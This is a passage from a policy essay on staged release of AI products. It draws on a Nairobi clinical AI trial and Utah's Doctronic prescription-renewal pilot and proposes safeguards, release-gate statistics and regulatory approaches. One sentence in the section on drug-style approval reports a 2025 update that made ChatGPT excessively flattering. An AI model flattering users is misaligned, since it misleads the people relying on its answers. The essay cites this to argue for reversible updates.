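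The two studies also show that asking patients what happened can reveal much more than waiting for staff reports. In the trial, research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and the investigators recorded six deaths and 27 hospital stays. The earlier study covered about four times as many visits, but its safety reports included only two deaths. Part of this gap arises because Penda's staff file a report only when they suspect a problem with Penda's care. Even so, a company that relies on such reports will probably miss much of what happens to patients.

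### Doctronic in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system made by the health technology company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

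The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to penalise Doctronic for the renewals as long as it kept to the terms. The system covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point.

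The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal afterwards. Doctors then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often the doctor and the AI agree, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) added only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase.

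That document was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. The board can only advise the state. A drug trial's monitoring board usually only advises too, but it sees the data as they accumulate. Utah was still inviting its medical board to review the pilot's data when the members objected.

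About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, some vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months, when the pilot was still in phase one, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The doctors worked with Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

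If those rates held in phase two, the AI would renew about 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a doctor would later disagree with about 65 of the renewals. Doctronic rated the disagreements in its early reports as minor to moderate risks, but a rare mistake could be much more serious. One drug on the list, flecainide, treats irregular heartbeats but can kill people who have had a heart attack. The AI asks about recent illness, but a patient may forget to mention something or not know how much it matters. Access to patients' existing health records would help in such cases, and in May the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make it a condition of the pilot.

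Utah gave patients notice, a way to complain to the state and the right to sue. But it didn't require a comparison group or follow-up calls to check on patients' health, and Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of. In October the state added three pilots, including one in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The new pilots came with outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

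### A protocol for a staged release

The table lists nine safeguards in the order a company would need them, with their main costs and the closest legal requirements in 2026.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public plan that names the risks and the reason for choosing the country | Competitors learn what is coming | California requires a safety plan for catastrophic risks. It need not explain the choice of country |
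| 2. Approval by a body the developer doesn't choose | Delay and fees | The EU requires approval for real-world tests of high-risk systems |
| 3. Notice in local languages and an easy exit | Translation, and running two versions at once | The EU requires notice, consent and exit for the same tests |
| 4. A reporting channel outside the company | Staff who know the language and can investigate | California and New York provide for public reports, but only of very severe incidents |
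| 5. An independent monitoring board | Experts' time and secure access to data | None |
| 6. Stopping rules | False alarms | The EU requires a company to fix the problem or suspend a high-risk test after a serious incident |
| 7. Compensation | Insurance or a reserve fund | No dedicated scheme, though ordinary liability law applies |
| 8. Publication of results | Bad publicity, and work to protect privacy | California requires a report when a new frontier model comes out, but not results from its first users |
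| 9. Continued access | Computing power and support | None |

Companies' own safety policies fill few of these gaps. They mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, not for how many users it harms during a release.

A company should publish its plan before the release so that it can't change its definition of success afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcomes in advance. Other things changed over those years, so this is moderately strong evidence. The plan should also explain the choice of country. Nobody outside Microsoft knows why it tested Sydney in India, which a plan published beforehand could have explained.

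The approving body should be independent because a sponsor that can choose its reviewers can look for lenient ones. In 2009, GAO sent a fake study of an invented medical device to three private American ethics boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. This is good evidence that lenient boards exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. There is also little evidence that ethics review reduces harm overall. Utah's arrangement is better than letting a company choose its reviewers, since the state's AI office can't grant a waiver without the regulator for the industry concerned. However, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its objectives include both protecting the public and fostering innovation, which could conflict.

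Strong evidence shows that trial participants often misunderstand what they have agreed to, but the evidence on what helps is weaker. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel concluded in a 2004 review that talking to participants for longer worked better than videos or other multimedia. A chatbot could explain the test in the user's own language and ask a question to check her understanding. The notice should include the main risks, which are not among the four disclosures that Utah's agreement specifies.

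Strong evidence shows that doctors and patients report only a small share of drug side effects, which is the reason for an outside reporting channel. A channel alone won't fix underreporting, so the company should also pay an independent team to contact a random sample of users, as the researchers in Nairobi did. If the team called 1,000 people in a pilot of 30,000, it could estimate how much harm the ordinary reports missed, as long as the harm was common enough to appear in the sample.

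A monitoring board needs a comparison group, as the disputed deaths in Indian trials showed. In the 1980s, many American doctors gave heart attack survivors flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, because both reduced irregular heartbeats. A trial then compared the drugs with a placebo, and its board recommended stopping both drugs in 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Evidence for monitoring boards comes mostly from individual trials like this one. In an AI release, some users could keep the previous version so that the board could compare the two.

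The board should have stopping rules before it sees any data, since a company that has announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away bad results. A rule could pause the release after a death that the board considers probably related to the chatbot, or after a fixed rise in conversations with signs of suicidal intent. Many trial boards have used such rules, but there is less evidence on which rules work best. A rule that is too strict would also stop useful products. The Nairobi trial had a board but no formal rule for stopping if the tool proved especially effective, because clinicians made the final decisions. A chatbot that talks directly to the public would have no clinician to catch its mistakes.

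Compensation should not depend on winning a lawsuit, given how long the families in Kano waited. Foreign trials have continued in India under rules that make sponsors pay compensation, but there is no good evidence that such rules make trials safer. Utah's AI law allows waivers to include restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, but the Doctronic agreement leaves patients to seek ordinary legal remedies. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, are due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured users will not have to prove negligence, but they will still have to prove that a defect caused the injury, and they will need access to a European court.

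The case for publishing results is also strong, because researchers have measured how much goes unpublished. A legal duty to publish needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41 per cent of clinical trials covered by an American reporting law had posted results on time. The approving body could refuse a company's next application until the company had published the results of its last release.

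Continued access matters most when a test succeeds. Robert Korom, Penda's medical chief, told TIME that the results had "shifted what we expect as standard of care" at Penda. In the later trial, the model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with the tool, so Penda could probably afford to keep it. Penda had also designed the assistant to work with other companies' models, which protects patients if OpenAI withdraws a model or raises its price. The evidence for a general rule of continued access is weaker, and comes mostly from famous cases where communities helped to test a medicine and then struggled to get it.

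### A release gate in numbers

A release gate is a stage that a company has to pass before giving a product to more people. Suppose a company wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its chatbot seriously harms no more than one user in 10,000. By the rule of three, it must find no serious harm among 30,000 users. If it hears about only half of the cases, it needs 60,000 users with no reports of serious harm. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chatbot will seriously harm about three of the first 30,000 users, or six of 60,000. Poor reporting makes the test more dangerous because more people have to take part.

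The table gives the chance that a chatbot passes a gate when every case is reported and one case is enough to fail it.

| Users at this stage | Upper limit on harm if it passes | Chance of passing if it harms 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it harms 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost zero | 5% |

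The gate of 30,000 users works well against the more dangerous chatbot, but it also stops the safer one about a quarter of the time. The company could reduce these false alarms by deciding in advance to run a larger stage and permit one case. It would need about 47,000 users to keep the same upper limit, and the safer chatbot would then pass 92 per cent of the time. However, more people would face the risk before the company knew how large it was. The company should still investigate a permitted case, since a single death may reveal a fault that it can fix.

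Passing the first stage would not justify an immediate launch to 100 million people. If the chatbot harmed just under one in 10,000 users, it could still harm nearly 10,000 people. A second stage of 300,000 users would limit that number to about 30 and give a much better estimate of the rate. For harms that also occur without the chatbot, such as suicide, the company needs the comparison group to estimate how many cases the chatbot caused.

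Each stage also needs to last long enough for harm to appear. In 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, starting each about ten minutes after the last. All six soon suffered organ failure. European guidelines now advise researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating others. A large AI company could recruit 30,000 users within hours, but if emotional dependence on a chatbot takes three months to develop, a two-week stage would reveal almost nothing about it.

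The two medical projects were small by this standard. If none of Utah's first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, even with a doctor checking every renewal. In the Nairobi trial, reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, which puts the upper limit on the risk at about one in 1,600. Researchers consulted about expanding that trial estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend it.

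### When should laboratory tests or trusted access come first?

A staged release is a poor way to learn what a company could find out without exposing anyone. Before release, the developer can check whether a model writes malicious code, gives the wrong number for a Kenyan crisis line or invents articles of Saudi law. It can also run the model silently alongside an existing product, as Penda did, and have reviewers judge the answers users would have received. These reviews can't show how users would react to the answers, but they catch plain mistakes.

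Small tests of this kind can make a tool look safer than it is. Penda's first audit found nothing unsafe in 100 cases, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above about 3 per cent. In the later trial, experts judged 4.2 per cent of 1,000 pieces of advice linked to red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two figures are compatible, since the second comes from a newer version and only from red alerts, but 100 cases were too few to establish whether the advice was safe.

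When the main danger is that users might harm other people, the company should start with trusted users, because a public pilot can include criminals whose victims live anywhere. If even one failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, the company shouldn't use a public pilot to test the model at all.

Release in one country makes more sense when the risk is moderate, the harm falls mostly on users and the product meets a local need. A Swahili health assistant eventually has to be tried with Kenyan patients and clinicians, and tests in California can't replace that. The company should still finish its laboratory tests in Swahili first.

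### Is drug-style approval too slow?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in *Safe before sale* (2023) that governments adapt the FDA's approach to large general-purpose models. Before release, developers would have to show that a model was safe, and regulators would examine the evidence themselves. Checks would continue after release, and developers would pay fees to help fund the regulators. This would reverse the burden of proof that Brundage complained about in OpenAI's account of iterative deployment.

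The most obvious objection is that trials take too long. Companies update their models every few weeks, while late-stage drug trials usually take years. The Nairobi trial enrolled its patients in just 12 weeks, but its results were not accepted for publication until June 2026, two years after GPT-4o came out. Agweyu and colleagues described their findings as a snapshot of one version. A company that had to wait for such a study before each update would leave users with known faults for months.

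But a regulator needn't require a full new trial for every update. Since 2022, American law has let medical device makers agree certain future changes with the FDA in advance, so they don't need new approval for each one. An AI company could similarly agree with its regulator that a minor update needs only repeated laboratory tests and close monitoring. The company would need new approval if the model gained a risky ability or if it opened the model to children. Because a developer can misjudge which changes are minor, as shown by the 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, every update should be easy to reverse.

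The other common objection is that approval favours large firms, which can spread the cost over more customers and already employ lawyers. This is a real risk. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that relies on clinical data, though it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI regulator could do the same and let small developers share a monitoring board. Basing the gates on the number of users also helps start-ups, because a company with 5,000 customers could keep operating under supervision and wouldn't need to pass the 30,000-user gate until it had grown. Doctronic reached an agreement with Utah despite being far smaller than OpenAI or Google.

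In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the full range of harms, risks can spread beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They thought regulators could overcome some of these problems with better tests and experience from other kinds of AI rules.

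Definitions are much easier to write for a particular use. In Utah, officials could list the drugs, say what the AI may do and decide what a doctor should check. Nobody could write a similar list for everything people do with ChatGPT. A regulator would do better to start with uses where it can define and count serious harms, such as prescribing medicine or offering companionship to teenagers, and require a gate for each.
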